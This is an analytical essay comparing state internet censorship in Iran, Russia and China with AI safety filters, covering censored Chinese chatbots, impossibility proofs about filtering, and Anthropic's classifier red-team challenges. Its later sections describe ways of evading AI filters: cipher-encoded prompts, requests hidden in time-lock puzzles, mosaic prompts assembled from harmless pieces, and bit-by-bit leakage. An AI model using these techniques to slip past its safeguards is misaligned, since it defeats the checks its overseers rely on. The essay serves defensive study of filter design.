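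Russia's whitelist of destinations is much harder to evade than Iran's whitelist of protocols. Even a perfect imitation of HTTPS fails if the proxy's address is not on the list. An evader needs a proxy inside an approved service, as with domain fronting, but most of the approved companies are Russian, and the state can order them to remove the proxy. Using a fixed line may be easier, as long as the whitelists apply only to mobile networks.

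Russia imposed many short, local shutdowns. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, a report by the VPN review site Top10VPN, counts 57 that year, most of them in a wave that began in May. The report groups similar outages together; one Russian monitoring group estimated more than 600 incidents over the summer alone. Russia also limited many Western websites to roughly their first 16 kilobytes of data, too little for most modern pages. Top10VPN estimates the total cost to Russia at $11.9 billion, including $3.73 billion from the 16-kilobyte limit.

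### What the cost estimates count

Most such figures descend from a method that West (2016) used in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, the study of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries that Fifield cites. For a nationwide shutdown, West multiplied the country's annual output by the fraction of the year affected and by the digital economy's share of output. He then added an allowance for losses elsewhere in the economy:

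*cost* = *annual output* × *days*/365 × *digital share* × (1 + 1.54)

The 1.54 comes from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 others. West gives the example of a week without internet in the United States, with annual output of $18.4 trillion and a digital share of 6%. The direct loss is about $21 billion, but West's figure is $54.1 billion, so the allowance for supported jobs makes up about three-fifths of the total. Probably not all of those jobs would stop producing anything during a short outage.

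Fifteen of the 81 cases were blocks on particular apps or services rather than shutdowns in the usual sense, and they account for 43% of the $2.4 billion. For these, West replaced the digital share with 0.23%, an estimate of how much free services such as Google, Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and Wikipedia together added to American output. Morocco blocked only voice calls in apps such as Skype and WhatsApp, for 182 days. But West's figure of $320 million is what the formula gives if a country with an output of $110 billion loses the full 0.23%, as though all those services had disappeared.

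West considers the total conservative because it leaves out lost taxes, lower productivity and damage to investors' confidence, and because records of shutdowns are incomplete. But his formula can also give figures that are too high. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost $90 million. West's formula would give about $400 million, assuming Egyptian output of about $236 billion and a digital share of 4.9%, his average for developing countries.

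Top10VPN's figures don't provide an independent check. They come from a calculator made by the monitoring group NetBlocks. Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* describes the calculator as a source of "rough estimates" built on methods from institutions such as Brookings, where West worked.

The formula also assumes that the whole digital economy stops and that every day costs the same. A domestic network or a list of approved sites keeps part of that economy running, and people adapt. Top10VPN stops counting a social media block after a year because it assumes users have moved elsewhere. If Iran's annual output is about $400 billion and the digital economy makes up 4.9% of it, the formula gives about $12 billion for the spring of 2026, which is probably too high for a shutdown that spared domestic services. But Iran's communications minister acknowledged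 direct losses and falling revenue in the technology sector and the digital economy, according to MTV Lebanon.

These estimates help compare the rough size of shutdowns, but they are a poor guide to what a government will tolerate because they measure losses to the country rather than to the censor. A government that fears being overthrown may accept the loss of several billion dollars of other people's income.

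### How long a state can keep it up

Fifield argued in 2017 that the limited length of shutdowns showed that even censors who could tolerate one "cannot afford to keep it up forever." Several later cases make that look too optimistic. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Internet Censorship Methods* (Master and Spafford, 2026) describes restrictions in Jammu and Kashmir that began in August 2019 and lasted about 18 months. Top10VPN lists shutdowns in Myanmar and Equatorial Guinea that lasted all of 2025. North Korea has long denied most of its citizens access to the outside internet.

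Iran counts more heavily against Fifield than Jammu and Kashmir or North Korea does. Its government blocked foreign connections that people and businesses across the whole country had relied on, and kept them blocked for almost three months. Jammu and Kashmir is a small part of India, so the government could cut it off while most of the national economy carried on. North Korea never let its economy depend on the internet.

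Iran's reopening of the border does not by itself support the older view that the damage had become unbearable, because a government can also end a shutdown when the emergency has passed. The design of Iran's restrictions is better evidence that damage matters. Iran kept fixed lines open in 2022 to limit the economic and political harm, and it built a domestic network that could run without the outside world. A state can apparently keep up default blocking for months or years if it confines the harm to people whose losses it can tolerate, or if it first exempts the uses it needs.

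### Default blocking in AI filters

The same should hold for AI. A filter that allows only requests it recognises as harmless can block a prompt written in cipher without decoding it. Evaders would have to make a harmful request look like a permitted one, such as a homework question. The difficulty of doing so depends on how carefully the filter checks. A filter that accepted any question mentioning homework would be about as weak as the Iranian filter that accepted "GET testing123".

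Default blocking will probably be harder for AI companies to sustain than for states. People use general-purpose models in ways that nobody could list in advance, and they can switch models more easily than an Iranian can avoid the national gateway. Companies are therefore likely to limit default blocking to a few subjects where misuse could be catastrophic and the lost revenue is bearable, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Even in those subjects, the block will probably shrink as the company identifies valuable uses and finds ways to exempt them, by topic or by customer.

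A strict block also gives evaders more reason to leave the filtered system altogether. Iranians need a satellite terminal to do that, which is expensive and risky to own, while someone refused by an AI filter may only need to download another model.

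## Filters inside Chinese online services and chatbots

A WeChat message sent from Guangzhou to Shanghai never leaves China, so it never passes through the Great Firewall. The state makes the companies that carry such messages responsible for censoring them. *The Locknet* (Batke and Edelson, 2025), a study published by the online magazine ChinaFile, calls this service-level censorship. An AI company similarly filters its own service, not a network that carries other people's traffic.

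### What a service knows about its users

A border filter mostly sees encrypted traffic, so it usually has to block a whole site or none of it, as China found with GitHub. A search engine can read each query, and Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) describes how search engines in China withhold results on some subjects and answer normally on others. Users may not notice the missing results, whereas they see a connection error when the firewall blocks a site.

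A service also keeps user accounts, so it can delete a post after publication, suspend the author or report them to the authorities. By 2012 the microblogging site Weibo was letting some users believe they had posted successfully while hiding their posts from everyone else, according to Batke and Edelson's chapter *Service-Level Censorship*. WeChat stopped telling users about censored messages in 2016. This secrecy probably makes evasion rarer, since people who don't know that a message failed have no reason to reword it.

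Chinese law makes the company liable for illegal content it misses, even if it didn't know beforehand that the content was illegal. The authorities can fine a platform, suspend it or revoke its license. *Meatspace*, Batke and Edelson's chapter on enforcement, mentions an extreme case in which the head of a video-streaming company received 42 months in prison for letting too much pornography circulate.

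The government gives companies orders about particular cases but no complete list of forbidden words. As Batke and Edelson point out, a company could use an official list as an excuse for leaving up anything the list omitted. Without a list, a company unsure of the limit may delete more than it has to. To check compliance, China's internet regulator also hired a research institute in 2020 to build a system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and record how they responded.

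Companies still censor less strictly than the state wants, because lively posts attract users. Research on Weibo's censored posts and internal chat logs found that platforms sometimes disobey directives for this reason. A Chinese platform weighs the state's penalties for missing banned posts against the users it would lose by removing acceptable ones.

### Keywords, images and reviewers

Citizen Lab found more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms, including Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing. Because an empty results page can mean either censorship or no matches, the researchers combined each text with a search that always has results. An empty page then had to mean censorship, and they narrowed the text down to the words that triggered it.

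Many rules apply only when several words appear together. A reviewer at a major search engine explained that "concentration camp" is not sensitive on its own but becomes sensitive next to "Xinjiang". Requiring combinations reduces false positives, but matching strings of letters still produces strange ones. In 2022 Weibo was restricting searches for "potato" because the word contains "pot", slang for marijuana. A journalist who noticed the restriction connected it with "little potato", a Chinese nickname for Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. Weibo was restricting the nickname too, but under a different rule.

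The number of rules is a poor measure of strictness. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Citizen Lab had not seen any platform use machine learning for real-time political censorship, probably because such a system would have to produce few false positives and keep up with what is sensitive from day to day.

Platforms also filter images. By 2017 WeChat was automatically checking for banned images, such as the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square. Huya, a livestreaming company, compares sound, images and text against its databases and sends whatever it flags to human reviewers.

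The reviewers work quickly. The search-engine employee said frontline staff check more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves less than three seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013) measured how fast posts disappeared from Weibo by following users who tended to write about sensitive topics. According to *Toward automatic censorship detection in microblogs* (2014), nearly 30% of the deletions came within 5 to 30 minutes of posting and up to 90% within a day. Weibo would have needed an estimated 4,200 workers to keep up that pace.

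Sandy Lu, who monitors Chinese censorship for the American company Two Six Technologies, told Batke and Edelson that Weibo's moderators remove the sensitive posts that attract the most engagement. Only about 2% to 3% of the posts Lu follows disappear, but those posts are not a representative sample and exclude any that Weibo blocked before they appeared.

### Altered spellings and real names

Chinese has many words that sound alike, and users have long written one in place of another to evade censors. They replaced the characters for *zhèngfǔ*, "government", with others that sound the same but mean "totally rotten", until censors banned those too. In 2015, posts with such substitutions still stayed up three times as long as similar posts without them. By 2021 Baidu and Tencent, WeChat's owner, had begun checking for substitutions, which removed most of the advantage.

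Users also rely on allusion. "May 35th" means June 4, the date of the 1989 massacre. Batke and Edelson's chapter *Evading the Locknet* cites a 2024 survey in which people described discussing current events through allegories or historical figures, posting pictures of text, and using throwaway accounts. An allusion works only if other readers understand it, so a censor can learn it too. Language models that read a whole conversation should help censors learn allusions with fewer staff. But in *The Future of the Locknet*, Batke and Edelson expect companies will still need people, because the meanings of words and the government's demands for removal keep changing.

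Throwaway accounts are becoming harder to get. Platforms must register users under their real identities, and in 2023 they began displaying the real names of people with large followings. In July 2025 the government introduced a single online ID, nominally voluntary, that identifies a user across many services. Losing an account can also cut a user off from payments and social services, since some apps combine these with messaging.

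### The rules for chatbots

A chatbot is harder to censor than a search engine because it writes a new answer each time, and even a harmless question can produce a forbidden answer. Companies can censor a chatbot through training, filters or both. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes both in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model itself had some censorship from its training, and the official app added filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects.

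By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the registration that China requires before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Regulators expect these services to meet a national standard that took effect that month, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). At least 90% of a model's unprocessed answers in a test must be free of 31 listed risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright, so the standard allows for some failures in training.

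Companies must also check what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and announce that they will suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal material. The standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. To limit overblocking, it also requires models to answer any question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. Testers should have at least 500 questions that a model ought not to refuse, including some about China's political system and history. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese AI companies are competing fiercely.

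### Five chatbots compared

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the filters on five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked every chatbot all 240 versions five times, starting a new chat each time.

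The researchers decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the service and compared it with what appeared on the screen, to distinguish filtering from refusals learned in training. A refusal the model has learned arrives like any other answer. When a filter is triggered, the traffic usually contains an error code or a warning, or the server sends text that the screen doesn't show. When asked who leads China, Qwen sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

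Some of the filters blocked the question before the model did anything. Others acted during or after the web search that a chatbot may run before answering, or once the answer had begun to appear.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Answer (62%) |
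| Qwen | 62 | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Question (89%) |

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose the questions to provoke censorship. They do show how differently companies under the same law behave. Some of the difference may come from training, since a filter has less to block when the model has already learned to avoid a subject.

On every service except Baidu-Chat, which almost never blocked questions, a filter that blocked a question once blocked it in all five runs. Blocks on answers were erratic. Of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked at least once, only 29 had it blocked in every run. The input filter receives the same text in each run, but the model writes a different answer each time, which may or may not contain something forbidden. DeepSeek blocked its own answers about China's leader in at least four of five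 runs in each language, because the answer almost has to include Xi's name.

Training was inconsistent too. Questions that drew a trained refusal at least once did so in only about three runs out of five on average. When asked five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, Qwen called the change a normal rotation of officials once and cited reports of an affair four times. The state may punish a company for a single bad answer, so the company can't rely on training alone.

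The output filters often acted too late. Chatbots send an answer in pieces as the model writes it so that users don't have to wait for the whole text, and a filter may detect a problem only after most of it has been sent. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer and hid most of it on the screen. When a service blocked a response after searching, it had already sent the search results to the user's computer. Kimi sent an average of 27 links per question, and the sites the five services linked to most often included some that the Great Firewall blocks, such as Wikipedia and The New York Times.

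Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked on input contained a keyword or combination of keywords that was enough to trigger the filter. Altered versions of all 41 input-blocked and all 197 output-blocked queries passed. They call their study a snapshot, and the services have changed since March 2025. The input filters, at least, seem to look for particular words, and filters trained on meaning may be harder to evade.

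### Why a porous filter still works

Computer scientists have repeatedly found that the border filter also lets through 3% to 25% of sensitive traffic when users make no attempt to evade it, according to Batke and Edelson. They argue that the system only has to be good enough for most people most of the time, and that a little inconvenience is often enough to put people off.

An experiment with Beijing university students supports this. From 2015 to 2017, researchers randomly divided 1,400 students between the ordinary censored internet and free uncensored access (*Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI). Chen and Yang (2019) report in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that free access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporary encouragement did,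 and the students kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They learned more and changed some of their beliefs, but passed little on to others. Chen and Yang conclude that the censorship could survive even if many more citizens had uncensored access. The lasting effect of encouragement also suggests that the students' lack of interest was partly a habit, which censorship may have helped to form.

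China makes evading censorship inconvenient well before anyone encounters a filter. Of the 108 most downloaded apps worldwide, 66 are unavailable to Chinese iPhone users, and Apple's Chinese app store offers no unapproved VPNs. Domestic services meet most everyday needs. One user of a circumvention tool moved a family chat to Signal, but the parents had little reason to stay there because everyone else they knew used WeChat. In a 2015 survey, about a fifth of Chinese internet users didn't know that foreign sites such as Google were blocked.

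Legal risk discourages people even though punishment is rare. One programmer had to pay more than a million renminbi for using a VPN, while most VPN users never hear from the police. Batke and Edelson compare this to speed limits, which many drivers exceed by a little but few by a lot. In another 2015 survey, of more than 2,000 people, nearly a quarter said they had changed a post several times to avoid censorship, and almost 7% said they had done this many times.

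Nobody knows how many people get around the border filter. Estimates put the share of internet users who do so at about 30% in 2015 and 2018 and about 3% in 2022, but they often rely on small samples or unexplained methods. A crackdown on VPNs that began in 2017 probably caused much of the apparent fall, and better domestic apps probably caused some of it. The circumvention tool Lantern had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later, though some of its users may have switched to other tools.

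Determined people in China can still reach blocked foreign sites. Black-market proxy services known as "airports" charge about $2 to $26 a month, and a single one may have tens of thousands of customers. Batke and Edelson suspect that the state could close many more but may not think it worth the effort. Most customers probably aren't dissidents. In a 2018 industry analysis, 54% of Chinese VPN users said they wanted better entertainment.

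### The casual and the determined

If AI services follow the same pattern, their filters will depend more on accounts, liability and habit than on detection. They will stop most casual users, who give up after one refusal, but will be much less effective against someone prepared to spend days rewording a request or to pay for access elsewhere.

That division suits a censor, who can ignore a few thousand determined readers as long as hundreds of millions don't try to get around the filters. It also suits an AI company that wants to reduce common, minor misuse. It works poorly for biological weapons, because one determined person could do enormous harm, so a company will have to rely more on detection there than Chinese platforms do.

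AI companies outside China also have less power over their users. When they close an account, the user doesn't lose a messaging app and a means of payment too, and can often open another account or switch to a competitor. Requiring accounts will therefore strengthen a filter most where the company verifies its customers' identities. Companies have little reason to verify everyone while customers can easily leave, but they would have more reason if the law made them liable for what their filters miss.

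## Proofs about what a filter cannot catch

Every censor described so far let some evaders through, though better equipment might have stopped many of them. Several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that an AI filter must miss some evaders however well a company builds it. How much these results should worry a company depends on their assumptions about the model, the filter and the evader.

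### Judging what a text means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines "censorship" as any method by which a provider restricts a model's inputs or outputs. The provider chooses a set *P* of permitted texts. The filter passes any text in *P* unchanged and replaces every other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A filter can easily check rules about form, such as a list of banned slurs, but the paper argues that no filter can reliably enforce rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes.

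Computer programs are one example. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, shows that no general procedure can work out from a program's text whether it will behave in some specified way, such as acting as malware. The problem is "undecidable", so no filter can sort every possible program correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and doesn't strictly apply to real computers. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is never wrong, and antivirus software is useful despite its mistakes.

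They have another proof that does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to put its answer into any reversible code, and the filter sees only the encoded answer. Any innocent text could then be a forbidden text in some code. So a filter that must block anything the user could decode into forbidden content has to block every answer or none.

This result does not apply to a filter that also reads the request, as Anthropic's newer classifier does, because the user normally has to explain the code to the model in the request. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the user and the model could avoid this by agreeing on a secret key in full view of the filter, using the Diffie–Hellman exchange that obfs3 used. But *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that a system that writes one token at a time, with little private memory,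 cannot produce standard public-key encryption unaided. It would need more memory or an outside tool, such as one that runs code.

### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

An evader may not need a code if they can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. A filter could judge every conversation correctly and still let all the pieces through. Ransomware, for example, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists largely of functions that ordinary software also uses.

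Even a filter that permits only two different answers can leak any text. The user lets one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for the forbidden text one bit at a time. At six characters a word and eight bits a character, 1,000 words would take about 48,000 requests. The attack would work only if the model composed the same text every time and the company ignored the unusual instructions.

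Ordinary mosaics need far fewer requests, but the user must know how the pieces fit together. For example, anyone can build any text from permitted letters, but only if they already know the text. A mosaic therefore helps more when the difficult knowledge is in the pieces than when it is in the assembly, and Glukhov and colleagues say the risk needs to be judged case by case. A company that examines whole accounts may notice pieces that belong together, unless the user spreads them over several accounts or companies.

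Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security and limit what an attacker can reach. One option is to accept only prompts that fit a short list of approved templates, such as a request to schedule a meeting with blanks for the names and the date. This strict whitelist removes most of what makes a general-purpose model useful. Another option is to give users, data and tools different levels of trust, so that text from an untrusted source can't trigger a sensitive tool.

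### A request locked in a puzzle

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with much less computing power than the model they protect. The final version is titled *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes anyone other than its maker a preset amount of computation to open.

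The standard puzzle, from 1996, starts with a number *r*. The solver squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two large primes *p* and *q*:

*solution* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The maker knows both primes and can replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the solution is 2⁴, or 16. A solver without the primes needs ten squarings. The maker's shortcut would still be quick in a real puzzle, where *t* could be in the billions.

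In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker uses these bits in place of the random choices a text-generating program makes among likely next words, so the result reads like any other prompt from that program. A model built for the purpose can recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

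The theorem holds for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, but only for filters limited to far fewer steps than the model. If the model can do *t* steps, the filter must be limited to fewer than *t*^ε, for some ε below 1. For example, if ε is one half and the model can do a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to fewer than a million steps, but not a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power. Still, a model that reasons at length can use far more computation on a prompt than a classifier that reads it once.

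The proof also depends on cryptography that may be weaker than the paper assumes. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name an algorithm, but *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive pointing to RSA and elliptic curves. RSA uses the same kind of number *n* as the puzzle. If somebody can now factor such numbers quickly, a filter could use the maker's shortcut to open the puzzle. Researchers have built other time-lock puzzles on a problem they expect to withstand quantum computers. The 2025 version of the paper left open whether the proof works with any such puzzle, while the 2026 version treats the conversion as easy.

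### A model built to be fooled

Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness exists, but not that any company has one. Their model searches every prompt for a puzzle. In the formal proof, the model also stores a list of forbidden requests, and the hidden message is only long enough to pick one. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore overstates the theorem.

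Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived. But they argue that an outside filter has to work for every model, because its designer can't see inside the model, and that flaws which once seemed artificial have later enabled real thefts. This argument is strongest for a regulator or customer who has to trust someone else's model. It is weaker for a company that trained the model itself, although even that company can't fully explain how its model works.

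The constructed model corresponds to the proxy in circumvention, because it can undo the disguise. Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, as users and servers do in obfs4. In those versions, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails, but someone attacking a commercial model normally shares no key with it.

Real models do follow simpler hidden instructions. Quanta Magazine describes an attack, inspired by the theorem, in which several commercial models decoded instructions that their filters had let through in a basic letter-substitution cipher. Ball and colleagues tried 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on two small filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. A simple cipher raised the share that got past Llama Guard from 34% to 88%, and past ShieldGemma from 79% to 92%. These figures don't show how many of the prompts would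 have produced harmful answers. Because ShieldGemma let most of the prompts through even without a disguise, the test is weak evidence about the stronger filters in the next section.

### A filter as strong as the model

If the filter had as much computing power as the model, it could solve the puzzle too, and the theorem about input filters would no longer apply. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety must get at least as much computing power as capability. Running a second model of equal size on every request would roughly double the computation, whereas Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added about a quarter.

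They see two further problems. A company with a filter that capable could use it in place of the original model, and if the filter is untrustworthy, the company has to find a way to control it too. The first problem is less serious than it sounds, because a filter only has to judge requests, and a model that does this well may not be the one customers want to talk to.

A defense that needs less computation is to filter the model's answer. A hidden request may get past the input filter, but if the model replies in plain language, the output filter has no puzzle to solve. Ball and colleagues accept that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, but their theorem about outputs concerns harm that neither the model nor the filter can assess. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The proof hides a puzzle in the answer that takes more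 computation to solve than any efficient filter can perform, even one that runs for longer than the model. The harm becomes apparent only in the outside world, or to a user willing to do the extra work. This describes slow or subtle damage better than instructions for a nerve agent, which a chemist could recognise.

The definition of harm is also partly the company's choice. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a test that each answer passes or fails, and notes that users, developers and regulators may want different tests. A company can decide that every encoded answer fails, which replaces the impossible task of judging hidden meaning with the easier one of recognizing encoded text.

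All these theorems assume that the filter can't see inside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) instead looks for harm in the model's internal states. A model must decode a hidden request before acting on it, so its internal activity may reveal the request even when the prompt doesn't. Nobody has proved that this method always works, and Glukhov and colleagues doubted that anyone could guarantee it, but the theorems don't rule it out.

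### A limited number of checks

Training usually makes harmful answers rarer without making them impossible. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) ask how much harm remains when a filter can query such a model only a limited number of times before choosing an answer. They prove that if training only multiplies the probability of each harmful answer by some positive number, the total probability of harm stays above zero. They also construct models whose harmful answers depend on a hidden feature that no efficient outside filter can detect, much like Ball and colleagues' versions with a secret key.

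The paper's main addition is a limit on how fast more checking helps. For some kinds of harm, the share that remains after *m* queries is at least proportional to *d*/*m*, where *d* measures how complicated the harmful set is. Doubling the queries would at best halve this minimum. The minimum approaches zero as *m* grows, so the theorem implies slow progress rather than a permanent floor. The paper only sketches its proofs, and the sketch for this theorem inverts the ratio at one point.

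Dutt and colleagues also claim that some harm remains for any fixed number of queries. This can be true only if the filter must return one of the model's own answers, since a filter that refused everything would let no harm through.

In their experiments, the harmful share of answers from a model with 120 billion parameters fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They interpret this as leveling off above zero, but the share fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries. They labeled answers as harmful partly by keywords, so some of the answers in the remaining 9% may be harmless text that a perfect filter would have allowed.

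### Possible in principle, costly in practice

None of these theorems measures how hard an evasion is to find or use. The puzzle in Ball and colleagues' proof, for instance, would need a long prompt, because two of the numbers it hides are each about as long as *n*. If *n* had 2,048 bits, a common size for RSA, and each word of the prompt carried five bits of random choice, those two numbers alone would take about 800 words.

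A filter can also block any prompt it can't decode. Few customers write in cipher, so blocking ordinary ciphers would refuse few innocent prompts, though these would include some from programmers who paste in encoded data. But Ball and colleagues' hidden prompts look like ordinary text, so the filter could stop them only by refusing innocent prompts about as often. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, because it applies only to filters that accept most innocent prompts.

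Circumvention researchers were in a similar position. They knew that a user could hide data inside a genuine internet phone call. The open questions were whether the hidden channel was fast and convenient enough for people to use and, following Fifield, whether blocking it would harm the censor more than the censor would tolerate.

The proofs therefore support the prediction that some private bypasses will survive, but they don't show whether an evader will need an hour or a year to find one. Making a bypass slow and awkward to use also protects an AI company less than it protects a censor, because an evader who needs only one answer can put up with the inconvenience.

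## Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has tried to measure how long an evader would need to get past its classifiers by paying people to break them.

### Training a filter from written rules

The constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers lists permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden subjects blocks too much. Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training examples by having a "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse, write questions on each subject and then both harmful and harmless answers. They used language models to translate and reword the examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. They also added harmless questions from contractors. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

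The output classifier has to score unfinished answers, although each training example has only one label, for the whole answer. In use, a single high score stops the answer for good, so the highest score so far matters more than the current one. The training gradually shifts from one to the other:

*prediction* = (1 − ω) × *current score* + ω × *highest score so far*

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Starting with only the highest score could make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from just one token in each answer.

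### The paid test and the improved version

Anthropic first tested its overcautious early prototype by inviting 405 people to jailbreak it, of whom 183 took an active part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An automatic grader compared their results with an unguarded model's answers, and none of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half as much detail.

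Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap. The results give this criticism some support. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, and more than 30 reports contained at least half the detail on the easiest question.

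Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this calculation treats the steps as independent and leaves out an attacker's ability to retry a question. An expert may also need help with only one step.

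The improved version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers reports a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against the unfiltered model and 4.4% against the filtered one. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the filtered model's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The narrow subject kept refusals down; when Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

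### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the second needed substantial changes for some questions.

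Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after spotting a new attack. But a well-funded group could work for much longer than a week and would have more at stake than a $20,000 prize.

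### A classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing found attacks that got past both classifiers, partly because the output classifier was not given the question. But the attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks concerned Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less.

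The "exchange classifier", which reads question and answer together, increased the computation needed for filtering by half, because a larger model had to read every answer. Screening in two stages reduced it again, but the first-stage classifier still used about a third as much computation per exchange as the second. If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic would take 100 units of computation, the first stage takes about 33 and the second, which runs on a tenth of the traffic, takes about 10. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total, and any further large reduction had to come from there.

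The next version used a linear probe as its first stage. As a model writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

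Two changes in training made the probe more accurate. Averaging its scores over 16 tokens kept a single odd word from triggering it. The training also gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored highest, so the probe was not penalized for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as the larger separate classifier. The two made fairly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens everything and supplies 55% of the second-stage score. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The impossibility proofs do not cover a filter that reads this internal activity.

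### Cost, refusals and red-team results

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
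|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

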